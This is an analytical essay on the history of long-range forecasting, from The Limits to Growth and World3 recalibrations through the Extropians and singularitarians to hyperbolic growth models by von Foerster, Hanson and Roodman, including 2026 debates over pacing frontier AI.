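Both sides had a point. The Sussex researchers were right that industry had long been getting more out of its materials. But past improvement doesn't guarantee that engineers can keep it up for another century, or that it will come soon enough in the places that need it. Neither group had measured how quickly technology was improving in each part of the economy, or what the improvement cost. Both had the modeller set the rate of improvement, and neither tried making it rise as technology advanced, as a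 singularitarian would want.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who much later devised tests for an approaching singularity, attacked Forrester's model in "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data" (1973). He complained that Forrester had not based the model's relationships on empirical evidence. He argued that Forrester had reversed the effect of income on population, since birth rates fall as countries become richer. He also objected that the model left out technical progress and allowed little substitution of plentiful materials for scarce ones.

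Forrester, Low and Mass replied in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974) that Nordhaus had misread the model on population. They argued that he had taken the effect of income with everything else held constant and compared it with figures from real countries, where food, crowding and much else also differ. With all the effects combined, they said, the model fitted his data well enough. This answered his most specific charge but did little to answer the objection about technology.

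Nordhaus was more generous about the project as a whole, and in an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento* he credited the MIT researchers with making explicit and quantitative what people had only vaguely sensed. Forrester told Oltmans (1974), in *On Growth*, that he felt much like the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had complained that most reviewers either misunderstood his book or would not face the questions it raised. Scepticism also came from RAND, where Wendy Allen concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (1975) that Forrester and Meadows had generally overstated how suitable their model was for making policy.

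The 2004 edition of The Limits to Growth made more allowance for technological progress. It included runs in which technologies improve by up to 4 per cent a year for as long as a problem persists, though at a cost and after a delay. With enough of these technologies, the world avoids a sudden collapse, but spending on them is so high that living standards decline.

Nordhaus (1992) returned to the question and estimated that limits on resources and the environment would reduce annual economic growth by roughly a quarter to a third of a percentage point. Technical progress had usually raised output per head by more than that, so by his estimate output per head would still grow if progress continued at about its usual rate.

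### Fifty years of data

In 2008 Graham Turner, a physicist at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, compared three of the original runs with data for 1970 to 2000 on population, food, services, industrial output, resources and pollution. He used the standard run, the run with generous technology and the stabilised run, and found that the standard run fitted best. He reached the same conclusion in 2014 with data up to 2010.

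Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated Turner's comparison with newer data and four runs from the later version of World3. This time, two runs fitted the data better than the standard run did. One assumes doubled resources and ends in a collapse from pollution, and the other assumes generous technology and ends in a milder decline. The result changed partly because Turner had not included the run with doubled resources. The stabilised run fitted worst in 2021, but Herrington described the differences between the runs and the data as "rarely big and sometimes insignificant".

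Resilience wrongly described Herrington's result as another good fit for the standard run. The error matters because the collapse in the standard run comes from a shortage of resources, whereas in the run that fit her data more closely, resources are plentiful and pollution causes the collapse.

The differences between the runs were small because they all come from the same model and follow roughly the same history until the team changes the settings, mostly in 1975. In the standard run, about 95 per cent of the resources of 1900 are still left in 1970, so scarcity has hardly begun to slow growth. For several decades after that, a world heading for collapse can look much like one heading for a gentle slowdown. A good match with the data up to 2010 is therefore evidence that Meadows and colleagues described growth well, but only weak evidence about how growth will end. Herrington found that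 the four runs diverge much more after 2020, so data from the 2020s and 2030s should be far more useful for telling them apart.

Researchers also lack accurate data on the physical limits. In *Understanding Global Systems Today*, Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) adjusted the later version of World3 to fit data from 1995 to 2012. They found that investment in reducing pollution and raising food production had exceeded the model's original assumptions, but they did not try to judge whether the world was heading for overshoot because of the missing data. The standard run and the run with doubled resources differ mainly in the total stock of usable resources, which depends partly on technologies that do not exist yet.

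Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to search for the settings that would bring World3 closest to the data, rather than asking which of the old runs fitted best. According to the commentary *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot*, they ran the model thousands of times, varying 35 settings to match eight series of figures. The new version still overshoots and collapses, and the decline begins within about a decade. Most quantities peak higher and a few years later than in the standard run. The settings that changed most include how long industrial machinery lasts and how long pollution takes to have an effect.

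The new settings make World3 a better description of the recent past, but they do not independently test its forecast of collapse. With 35 settings and only eight data series, quite different combinations of settings may fit about equally well. More importantly, Nebel and colleagues kept the original feedback loops. The MIT team had said from the start that these loops, rather than the exact numbers, produce the collapse, so it is unsurprising that new numbers gave the same pattern. A stronger test would compare how well World3 and a rival model in which technology keeps improving predict data that neither had been fitted to.

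Some supporters now put more weight on the timing than Meadows and colleagues did. *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, a commentary on the new version, accepts that such models are not generally predictions, but claims that a collapse is now nearly close enough to forecast like the path of a tropical storm. World industrial output was still growing in 2025, and a long, worldwide fall beginning in the next few years would be strong evidence for World3. If output keeps growing through the 2030s, both the standard run and the new version will have been wrong, at least about the timing.

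### The bet on five metals

In 1980 two well-known opponents in this debate found a quicker way to test part of it. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, expected a growing population to make resources scarcer. The economist Julian Simon expected them to become cheaper, because high prices encourage people to find new deposits, recycle more and invent substitutes. Simon offered to bet on any raw materials Ehrlich chose. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, picked $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it.

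World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the price of the metals fell by more than half. In October 1990, Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon won clearly, but he was lucky with the dates. Metal prices were high in 1980, and a deep recession soon reduced demand. The price of tin fell especially far, partly because an international cartel that had been holding it up ran out of money in 1985. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later calculated that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in about 61 per cent of the ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008.

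Ten years is too short for a test of this kind, because booms and recessions move metal prices much more than the gradual depletion of ore does. The result also did not count against World3, because serious shortages in the standard run come decades after 1990. Meadows and colleagues could have taken Simon's side of the bet without contradicting their model.

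## Where did singularitarian forecasting come from, and what is it for?

Singularitarian forecasting grew partly out of the argument over *The Limits to Growth*. In the 1970s and 1980s, a few American scientists and engineers tried to show that technology could push those limits much further away. Some of their readers later formed the first groups devoted to the singularity. Herman Kahn and the MIT team described futures for other people to act on, but many singularitarians wanted to build or prevent the future they forecast.

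The main history of the early period is *The Visioneers* (2012) by the historian W. Patrick McCray. He uses "visioneer" for someone who has a grand idea about the future, does the engineering calculations to support it, and gathers a community around it. His two main examples are Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who designed space colonies, and Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT who popularised nanotechnology, by which he meant building things atom by atom.

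### From space colonies to molecular machines

Keith Cooper, the editor of *Astronomy Now*, explains in an article on McCray's book that O'Neill thought humanity could stagnate, as the Club of Rome seemed to recommend, destroy itself in a nuclear war, or expand into space. O'Neill wanted to build colonies in huge rotating cylinders, whose spin would replace gravity. Electromagnetic catapults called mass drivers would throw building materials off the Moon, and the colonists would earn their living by selling solar power to Earth. O'Neill and a group of MIT students, including Drexler, built laboratory prototypes of the mass driver. His admirers founded the L5 Society, named after a point in the Moon's orbit where a colony could stay in place with little effort.

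McCray argues that O'Neill and Drexler were reacting to the Club of Rome. Many people took its forecasts as a warning, but the visioneers "viewed them as a challenge", according to the Science History Institute's review, *A Future Without Limits*. This explains O'Neill's public campaign better than it explains his idea, because he had started thinking about space colonies in 1969. That year he asked a class of physics students whether a planet's surface was the right place for an expanding industrial civilisation. *The Limits to Growth* came out three years later and gave him a position to argue against and a public already worried about resources.

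Reason's *Premature Prophets* dates the peak of the space-colony movement to the late 1970s. O'Neill had counted on the Space Shuttle for cheap and frequent flights, which it never provided. The Space Review adds that the pessimism of the 1970s, which had made leaving Earth attractive, faded in the 1980s. But McCray sees O'Neill's influence in later private space companies.

Drexler already favoured settling space as an answer to *The Limits to Growth* when he discovered O'Neill's work, according to another article in The Space Review. He later described "assemblers" in *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986), molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. The book's tenth chapter is also called "The Limits to Growth".

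Times Higher Education's *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray* reports that both men believed they had refuted the thesis of 1972, and McCray's subtitle refers to a "limitless future". Drexler was more cautious in his own chapter, where he wrote that "Malthus was essentially right" and that endless exponential growth was a fantasy, even in space.

Drexler's reason was that settlers can't travel faster than light, so the region they occupy can grow no faster than a sphere whose radius increases at a constant speed. The volume of the sphere, and roughly the resources in it, grows with the cube of the time. If population grew by 2 per cent a year, it would increase about 400 million times between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year of expansion, while the available resources would increase eightfold. He estimated that unchecked population growth would overrun the available resources within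 one or two thousand years at most.

He also expected technology to stop improving, in one field after another. The number of ways to arrange a given set of atoms is finite, so for any clearly defined goal, some arrangement must be best. He estimated, for example, that the strongest possible material would be about ten times as strong as the best steel wire of the time. He made an exception for art and mathematics, where people keep changing their standards.

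Drexler therefore accepted that limits exist but thought that Meadows and her colleagues had put them far too close. He complained that they had tried to describe the limits to growth without first examining the limits to technology. According to Drexler, Mihajlo Mesarovic, a co-author of the second report to the Club of Rome, presented a similar world model at MIT in 1981. When asked whether he or his colleagues had allowed for even one future breakthrough comparable to the car or the computer, Mesarovic answered "No".

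This was a stronger version of the objection from the Sussex researchers, who had only asked for steady improvement. But nobody could measure the costs and speed of Drexler's assemblers, because nobody had built one. Other scientists doubted that they could work, and Cooper notes that most of what people now call nanotechnology is a branch of mainstream chemistry.

In *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*, Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, divides people into "limiters" and "growthers". Drexler was a growther about the next few centuries but a limiter about the next few thousand years.

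Drexler's most lasting contribution to the singularitarians may have been the argument that people would have to control technology themselves. Kahn and the MIT team had both described forces that would end growth, but Drexler expected nothing to stop technology soon. He suspected that people found nearby limits comforting because, if nature is going to halt the race, nobody has to control it. He described a world with "no automatic brakes", and opened his next chapter by warning that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines threatened life on earth. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which he wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, also warns that the benefits of nanotechnology would not be automatic, in a chapter on limits and downsides (available from the Foresight Institute).

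### From a mailing list to the AI laboratories

The Extropians combined these ideas with several others. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, according to Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025), a critical account of such movements. They subtitled it "Vaccine for Future Shock", after Alvin Toffler's book. The movement's name was meant as the opposite of entropy, the physical measure of disorder.

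Entropy was already part of the argument about limits. Drexler had spent several pages attacking the activist Jeremy Rifkin, who claimed that industry was dispersing the earth's materials for good. Drexler asked readers to imagine salt water in a sealed bottle, half in sunlight and half in shade. The water evaporates on the warm side and condenses on the cool side, leaving the salt behind, even though only energy has entered the bottle. The earth also receives sunlight and radiates heat into space, so materials people have scattered are not necessarily lost.

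The Extropians' email list reached more people than their magazine. Drexler sometimes contributed, and said he agreed with most of their ideas. Nick Bostrom, later a leading philosopher of AI risk, was active on the list as a graduate student, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was also a member. The first issue of *Extropy* had treated artificial intelligence as one of many subjects, along with life extension, space colonies and libertarian politics. In his *Singularitarian Principles* of 2000, Yudkowsky put artificial intelligence ahead of everything else, because he thought minds smarter than humans could solve the other problems.

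His Singularity Institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. He started it with Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Drexler, More and Bostrom spoke at the first one, at Stanford University, as did doubters such as the environmental writer Bill McKibben. In 2010 the speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were founding the AI laboratory DeepMind. They used the occasion to approach Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Christopher Olah, who spoke in 2012, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

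Kurzweil also co-founded Singularity University with Peter Diamandis in 2008, with money from Google, Autodesk and other firms. It offered courses on fast-moving technologies to entrepreneurs and executives. Cooper counts Diamandis's asteroid-mining company among the heirs of O'Neill's movement.

*The Singularity is Nigh!*, Farrell's 2023 essay for *The Economist*, traces a line from Vernor Vinge through Yudkowsky to OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit so that it would take the dangers of AI seriously. Some of its staff later left to start Anthropic because they had decided that OpenAI cared more about AI's opportunities than its dangers.

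The laboratories took their main technical method, training neural networks, from decades of university research that owed little to Vinge or the Extropians, so Farrell goes too far when he says that "our future is currently being built around" Vinge's essay. The singularitarians supplied some early money and recruits, and a reason to aim at machines that could do everything people can. Drexler also turned to AI. The EA Forum's entry *Eric Drexler* records that he became a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and worked on the risks of AI.

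### Who paid, and who listened

The older forecasters mostly worked for clients who had decisions to make, such as the US Air Force. These clients could use several scenarios at once, and they could find Kahn's work useful without sharing his beliefs about the year 2176.

The Club of Rome had no power to carry out its recommendations, so it had to persuade governments and the public. It paid for the MIT study with money from the Volkswagen Foundation and launched *The Limits to Growth* at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 2 March 1972. Gordon recalled that the ceremony was grand and that the *Washington Post* carried a very critical review the same day by two researchers from Resources for the Future. Cooper puts the book's readership at 12 million.

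The singularitarians began with an audience of enthusiasts and then found donors and investors. Thiel gave money to both the Singularity Institute and DeepMind. Jed McCaleb, who had founded a bitcoin exchange, later donated $500,000 to the institute. In 2012 Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering at the personal invitation of its co-founder Larry Page. Patrons like these could pay engineers to make a forecast come true, instead of preparing for it as an air force might.

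Different patrons reward different kinds of forecast. A planner benefits from hearing about several futures, including dull ones. Someone who donates money to bring about or prevent a single event has to believe that the event is fairly likely and close enough for the money to matter, so an organisation that depends on such donors has a reason to stress that the event is both likely and close. McCray told Cooper that O'Neill and Drexler had imagined futures they could take part in, more than two or three years away but well short of two or three hundred, whereas Kahn wrote about 2176, a year he could not have hoped to see.

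This is a reason to check singularitarian dates carefully, but futurism's older patrons also created pressures. The Air Force had an interest in hearing about dangerous enemy weapons, and RAND relied heavily on its own people for the 1964 survey.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about people can change what happens, because they can hear it and react, whereas predicting an eclipse has no effect on the Moon. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described the "self-fulfilling prophecy". If depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A self-defeating forecast prevents what it predicts, as when a warning of traffic jams persuades drivers to stay at home.

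A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose a disaster has a 40 per cent chance of happening if nobody takes precautions, and people take more precautions when they think it is more likely. Suppose, for simplicity, that publishing a probability *p* lowers the true chance to 40 per cent of (1 − *p*). A published forecast of 40 per cent will be wrong, because it reduces the chance to 24 per cent. The forecast that remains correct after publication solves *p* = 0.4 × (1 − *p*), which gives about 29 per cent. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that at least one such forecast exists if the public's reaction has no sudden jumps. But the forecaster has to know how people will react in order to find it, and that may be harder than predicting the disaster.

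Self-fulfilling forecasts are more awkward, because more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose a new technology has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within ten years without heavy investment and an 80 per cent chance with it. If investors fund it heavily only when the published forecast is above 50 per cent, a forecast of 10 per cent would be correct, and so would one of 80 per cent. Studying the technology more closely would not settle which forecast to publish, because the outcome depends on what investors believe.

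Moore's law is partly a case of this kind. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, and he later changed this to every two years. Each chip company then planned its products on the expectation that its rivals would keep to the schedule, and suppliers developed the equipment the companies would need. Becker concludes that the law "was a decision". It also depended on what chip technology allowed, since no amount of planning could have made aircraft double in speed every two years. But he is right that Kurzweil treats the trend too much like a law of nature, because it would end if companies stopped paying for it.

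Meadows and her colleagues hoped that people would read the standard run, limit growth and avoid the collapse it forecast. The graphs would then have looked wrong, but the project would have succeeded. This makes warnings hard to score. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, a critic has to find out whether people acted on the warning and whether their actions could have prevented the disaster.

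Yudkowsky meant his warnings about AI to prevent a disaster, but they may have helped start the race that he thought would cause one. He told people that machines would become extremely powerful and would probably be dangerous. Investors and engineers could believe the first claim and discount the second, or conclude that careful people had better build the machines first. In 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up human-level AI, by getting many people interested in it and helping DeepMind raise money.

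Becker also objects that Kurzweil writes about what people "will" do with nanotechnology and AI, rather than what they may choose to do. Becker argues that this spares forecasters who build what they forecast any responsibility for the consequences, because it implies they only followed a path that technology would have taken anyway. The objection fits Kurzweil better than Yudkowsky, who usually held that people could not avoid powerful AI forever but could still affect how it turned out.

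### Religion and class

Several critics have explained singularitarian belief by what its believers want. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers. He found in both groups a discontent with the present world, a hope for a new one, and an expectation of living there in a perfected body. For Kurzweil and Moravec, that body would be a machine or a simulation. Farrell compares the factions in AI to religious sects, one worshipping progress and the other terrified of godlike machines.

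Becker gives a more personal account. Kurzweil was 22 when his father died, and he has kept fifty boxes of his father's belongings, which he hopes an AI will one day use to recreate him. Becker thinks the whole project is driven by a wish to abolish death, and by the wish of people who understand computers to live in a world where computing controls everything.

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil emphasised money and power. In a 2017 Boston Review essay, she classified futurists by whether they believe in a singularity and whether they worry about the future.

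| | Not worried | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Believes in a singularity | Kurzweil and rich technologists, with little left to fear except illness and death | Yudkowsky's followers, many effective altruists and, loosely, Musk |
| Doesn't believe in one | Speakers and company futurists who promote new technology | O'Neil and others concerned about the algorithms that employers, lenders and courts already use |

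Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. O'Neil wrote that her own group had no money and little influence, and that most of its members were women, gay men or people of colour. She thought the optimists in the top row, mostly white men who had never been oppressed, assumed that a system that worked for them must be good. She also accused company futurists of repeating their predictions until the public accepted that future as normal, which would be a deliberate use of the self-fulfilling forecast.

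Scott Alexander answered her in the Slate Star Codex post *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*. He mainly complained that she described the social class, sex and race of each group but gave no argument about whether a singularity would happen. He compared her with Samuel Madden, an Irish clergyman who published a novel in 1733 about letters sent back from the twentieth century. Madden's future had no new technology, and his letter-writers still complained about Catholics.

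Alexander was right that motives don't show a forecast to be false. A person who badly wants to live forever may still be right about computers. Geraci's comparison doesn't show this either, since a secular forecast of a great change will resemble an apocalypse whether or not the change is coming. Becker also attacks Kurzweil's evidence directly, with arguments that don't depend on what he says about Kurzweil's father.

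The older futurists are another problem for O'Neil's explanation. The MIT team were worried and did not expect a singularity, which puts them in the same box as O'Neil, yet businessmen and officials sponsored their work. Kahn had accused the opponents of growth of defending the comforts of the upper classes. If each side can explain the other's beliefs by class, such explanations can't settle which side is right. Motives matter more when readers have to take a forecaster's word for something, such as a company's description of an unreleased product.

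O'Neil also argued that talk of distant machines draws attention away from the harm algorithms are doing now. Alexander answered this only in part, by pointing to the Asilomar AI conference, whose organisers cared mainly about the far future but gave a good deal of time to biased algorithms. Farrell's counterexample is the British government's 2023 AI summit, which concentrated on existential risk and AI's promise while other subjects went to an unofficial "AI Fringe".

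### Stop, continue or slow down

Forecasters in each tradition also disagreed about what governments and companies should do. Meadows and her colleagues wanted to stop growth, and Kahn wanted it to continue. Drexler thought people should look for ways to guide the worldwide race in technology. He rejected both halting the development of technology and leaving it alone, and he thought Western protest movements could not hold the race back.

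Yudkowsky once hoped to hasten the singularity, but in a 2023 *Time* article he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems.

By 2026, people building such systems were asking for a slower pace. *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, was one call from inside AI companies. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The other two proposals need the agreement of competitors or foreign governments.

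The demand of 1972 was far wider. It covered how many children people had and how much every country produced, whereas the calls of 2026 concern one technology and a fairly small number of companies. The narrower scope should make an agreement easier to monitor, but any company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to the others. A coordinated slowdown could also serve the interests of whichever company is ahead by protecting its lead. As with O'Neil's argument, this is a reason to examine a proposal's terms closely, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

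Others in industry and government rejected a slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and that this was tantamount to murder. His argument depends on the size of the risk from AI. About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by at least three-quarters of a percentage point. People will side with Andreessen if they think the chance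 of such a disaster is much smaller than that, or that delay would not reduce it, for instance because less careful developers would take the lead.

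## What shape of growth does each tradition assume?

Herman Kahn expected growth to level off, the MIT team's *The Limits to Growth* projected an overshoot followed by a decline, and singularitarians expect growth to keep accelerating. Kahn and the MIT team thought that the percentage growth rate must eventually fall as a population or an economy gets larger. Many singularitarians think that it rises, because a larger economy can support more research, and research makes the economy grow.

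### The equations

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. Anything that grows at 2 per cent a year doubles about every 35 years, however large it gets.

The logistic equation adds a ceiling, *K*:

growth per year = *r* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*K*)

Here *y* is the size of the population or economy and *r* is the growth rate it would have with no ceiling. While *y* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The percentage growth rate falls to half of *r* when *y* reaches half of *K* and approaches zero as *y* approaches *K*, so *y* follows an S-curve over time.

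The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about the ceiling. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and *r* is 2 per cent a year. After 50 years it has reached 2.67 if the ceiling is 100, 2.71 if the ceiling is 1,000, and 2.72 if there is no ceiling. Ordinary measurement errors would hide these differences. After 300 years the figures are about 80, 288 and 403.

A logistic curve never passes its ceiling, because growth slows immediately as the population rises. If growth responds instead to the size of the population some years earlier, the population can overshoot the ceiling. At 2 per cent growth a year, a delay of more than about 18 years is enough to cause this. World3 has several such delays, and overshoot can also lower its ceiling, so its runs tend to end in collapse rather than just oscillate around the limit.

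Hyperbolic growth replaces the brake with an accelerator:

growth rate = *r* × (*y*/*y*₀)^*b*

*y*₀ is the starting size, *r* is the starting growth rate, and *b* measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If *b* is zero, growth is exponential. If *b* is greater than zero, the formula reaches infinity after 1/(*b* × *r*) years. Each case in the table starts at 2 per cent a year.

| *b* | Growth rate each time *y* doubles | First three doublings take | Formula reaches infinity |
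|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Halves | 50, 100 and 200 years | Never |
| 0 | Stays the same | 35, 35 and 35 years | Never |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | 29, 21 and 15 years | After 100 years |
| 1 | Doubles | 25, 12.5 and 6.25 years | After 50 years |

With *b* at 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into 50 years. A smaller positive *b* only postpones the date when the formula reaches infinity, to 500 years away at 0.1. No real population or economy can become infinite, so the formula must stop working by that date, and it doesn't describe what happens instead.

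Kahn thought that the percentage growth rate of world output had been rising for centuries and would peak between about 1975 and 1985, whereas in a simple logistic S-curve it falls from the start. He and the singularitarians could therefore agree about most of economic history. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post on the doubling times of world output, lists doublings of 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last of them ending in 1975. The next took 20 years. On these figures Kahn dated the turning point well, and the dispute is about whether the slowdown since then is permanent.

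Some singularitarians use formulas that never become infinite. Ray Kurzweil, for example, reached his date for the singularity, about 2045, by extending curves for the price of computing, which remain finite in every year.

### Doomsday on a Friday

The best-known hyperbolic forecast is a 1960 paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They accepted that a population of fruit flies in a milk bottle follows an S-curve, because more flies means more competition for food. But they suggested that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger human population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and so might grow faster.

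They collected 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years and fitted this formula:

population = 179 billion ÷ (years left)^0.99

"Years left" counts down to late 2026, and the corresponding value of *b* is about 1.01. The three researchers gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, but they still named Friday, 13 November 2026 as the day the population would become infinite. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster did not really believe this would happen and used the equation to get attention. The forecast was a conditional projection, like the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*. He and his colleagues wanted governments to bring birth rates down.

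| | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

The formula's predictions held up well for more than thirty years, and if anything they were too low. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms observes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. The population fell behind very soon afterwards.

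The growth rate had fallen below the rate the formula required about twenty years earlier. In 1970 the formula required growth of 1.7 per cent, and actual growth was about 2.1 per cent. In 1980 it required 2.1 per cent, and actual growth was only about 1.8 per cent. By 2020 it required 14 per cent, and the population was growing by about 1 per cent. A total that has been running ahead of a curve can stay close to it for decades after its growth has slowed, so anyone who checks only the total will notice the slowdown late. This is another reason to be careful with World3's good matches to past data.

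*End of the world in 2026?* compares the old formula with newer population data and suggests that the formula failed because it had no limit on resources. The timing and location of the slowdown don't support this. Birth rates fell first in rich countries, where food was plentiful, which fits Kahn's explanation much better.

In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes the failure as a broken feedback loop. More people had meant more inventions, which made it possible to feed more people. Once families stopped having more children as their wealth grew, technology could still make people richer, but it no longer produced many more inventors. Alexander suggests that AI could restart the loop by turning money into researchers directly. If he is right, growth could accelerate again even though population growth has slowed.

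### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson forecast a dramatic acceleration without assuming hyperbolic growth. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. The fit suggested that farming had replaced hunting, whereas industry had grown alongside farming, which made the transition to industry smoother.

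In a later post, *The Great Cycle Rule*, Hanson gives rough doubling times of a quarter of a million years for foragers, a thousand years for farmers and fifteen years for industry. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 67 times as fast as farming. If another mode of growth brought a similar increase in speed, the world economy would double every three to twelve weeks. In the 2000 paper, Hanson wrote of a doubling time in days, and thought that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode might appear within a century.

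A new mode of growth could exist for a long time before anyone noticed it. Suppose one activity makes up a millionth of an economy and doubles every 15 years, while everything else doubles every 1,000 years. After 200 years, the fast activity still accounts for less than 1 per cent of output. After 300 years, it accounts for nearly half.

Hanson had only two transitions from which to forecast a third, an obvious weakness that he acknowledged. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes him as saying that the conclusion holds if one takes the sequence of modes seriously and if the next transition resembles the earlier ones. His figures also changed considerably. In June 1998, in a message to the Extropians' email list titled *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), he had suggested a doubling time of between one month and four years, starting within the next fifty years or so. An economy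 that doubles every four years would be extraordinary but recognisable, since a few countries have come fairly close to that rate. One that doubles every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

Hanson's growth modes together resemble a hyperbola if the sequence continues. If each mode goes through about as many doublings as the one before but doubles a hundred times faster, it lasts about a hundredth as long, so the lengths of all future modes add up to a finite number of years.

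### Roodman's random histories

David Roodman applied von Foerster's equation to world output while working for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) added a term for depreciation and a random shock at every moment. An epidemic, for example, might delay an important invention by centuries. Because of these shocks, his equation produces a range of possible histories with a probability for each.

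He added the shocks for a statistical reason. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* on the EA Forum, a contributor who appears to be Roodman explains that any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, can fit the past if the modeller adds an error term without saying how the errors arise. A model that specifies the errors can fail, because it also implies how far history should stray from the curve. The same contributor concedes that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may not be more insightful than a verbal argument.

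Roodman preferred the version that starts in 10,000 BC, which gave a *b* of 0.55. Most of the historical figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the fitted equation implied. When he ran the equation forward from 2019, output became infinite in 2047 in the median case, with a standard error of eight years. Two other datasets gave 2041 and 2060. The probability that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10^69.

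That last figure assumes that the equation is exactly right, so it is not the chance of avoiding a singularity. Roodman did not believe the equation was exactly right, since infinite output would break the laws of physics. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. Output might increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, as in Good's intelligence explosion. The same curve could also lead to a collapse like World3's if growth destroyed something essential, such as natural resources.

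The 2047 date also assumes faster growth than the world had in 2019. Without the random shocks, output reaches infinity in 1/(*b* × *r*) years. With *b* at 0.55, reaching it in 28 years requires output to be growing by about 6.5 per cent a year at the start. According to Roodman, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 per cent a year. Starting from that rate, with the same *b*, output reaches infinity in about 2070.

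The early data are mostly guesses. Roodman set income at $400 a head for 10,000 BC and earlier, and filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income and population rose and fell together. Historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death because workers were scarcer, but in his series world income per head falls over the fourteenth century. To test the effect of bad data, he lowered all the past figures, the oldest ones most, which moved the median date only to 2050. Raising them in the same way moved it only to 2043. But this test shifts all the figures in the same direction, so it doesn't test for errors that make one ancient period look too rich and another too poor.

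Roodman's best argument is theoretical. One person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it, so when people, machines and knowledge all increase together, output should increase more than proportionally, which makes growth accelerate. Economists have found it harder to explain why US income per head has grown steadily, by about 1.7 per cent a year, since 1820. The usual explanation for steady growth is population growth, but US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s.

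*Are we approaching the singularity?*, another EA Forum discussion, contains two replies. One is that population growth may have caused most of the historical acceleration, in which case the trend ended when birth rates fell. The other is that periods of fast and slow acceleration tend to persist, which Roodman's shocks don't allow for. The contributor who made these points thought about forty years of relative stagnation should delay the forecast by at least 20 to 40 years. A delay of 20 to 40 years would move the median from 2047 to between 2067 and 2087, close to the date that actual growth gives.

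### Milestones from the Big Bang to the computer

Kurzweil and the Russian physicist Alexander Panov tracked the time between major events instead of population or economic output. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted milestones such as the first cells, language, writing and the computer, and showed that the gaps between them had become steadily shorter. Critics accused him of choosing events that fitted the trend, so he added lists from fifteen sources, including encyclopedias and individual scientists. Panov's series, published in 2005, ran from the origin of life to the information revolution of the late twentieth century, and each gap was about 2.7 times shorter than the one before.

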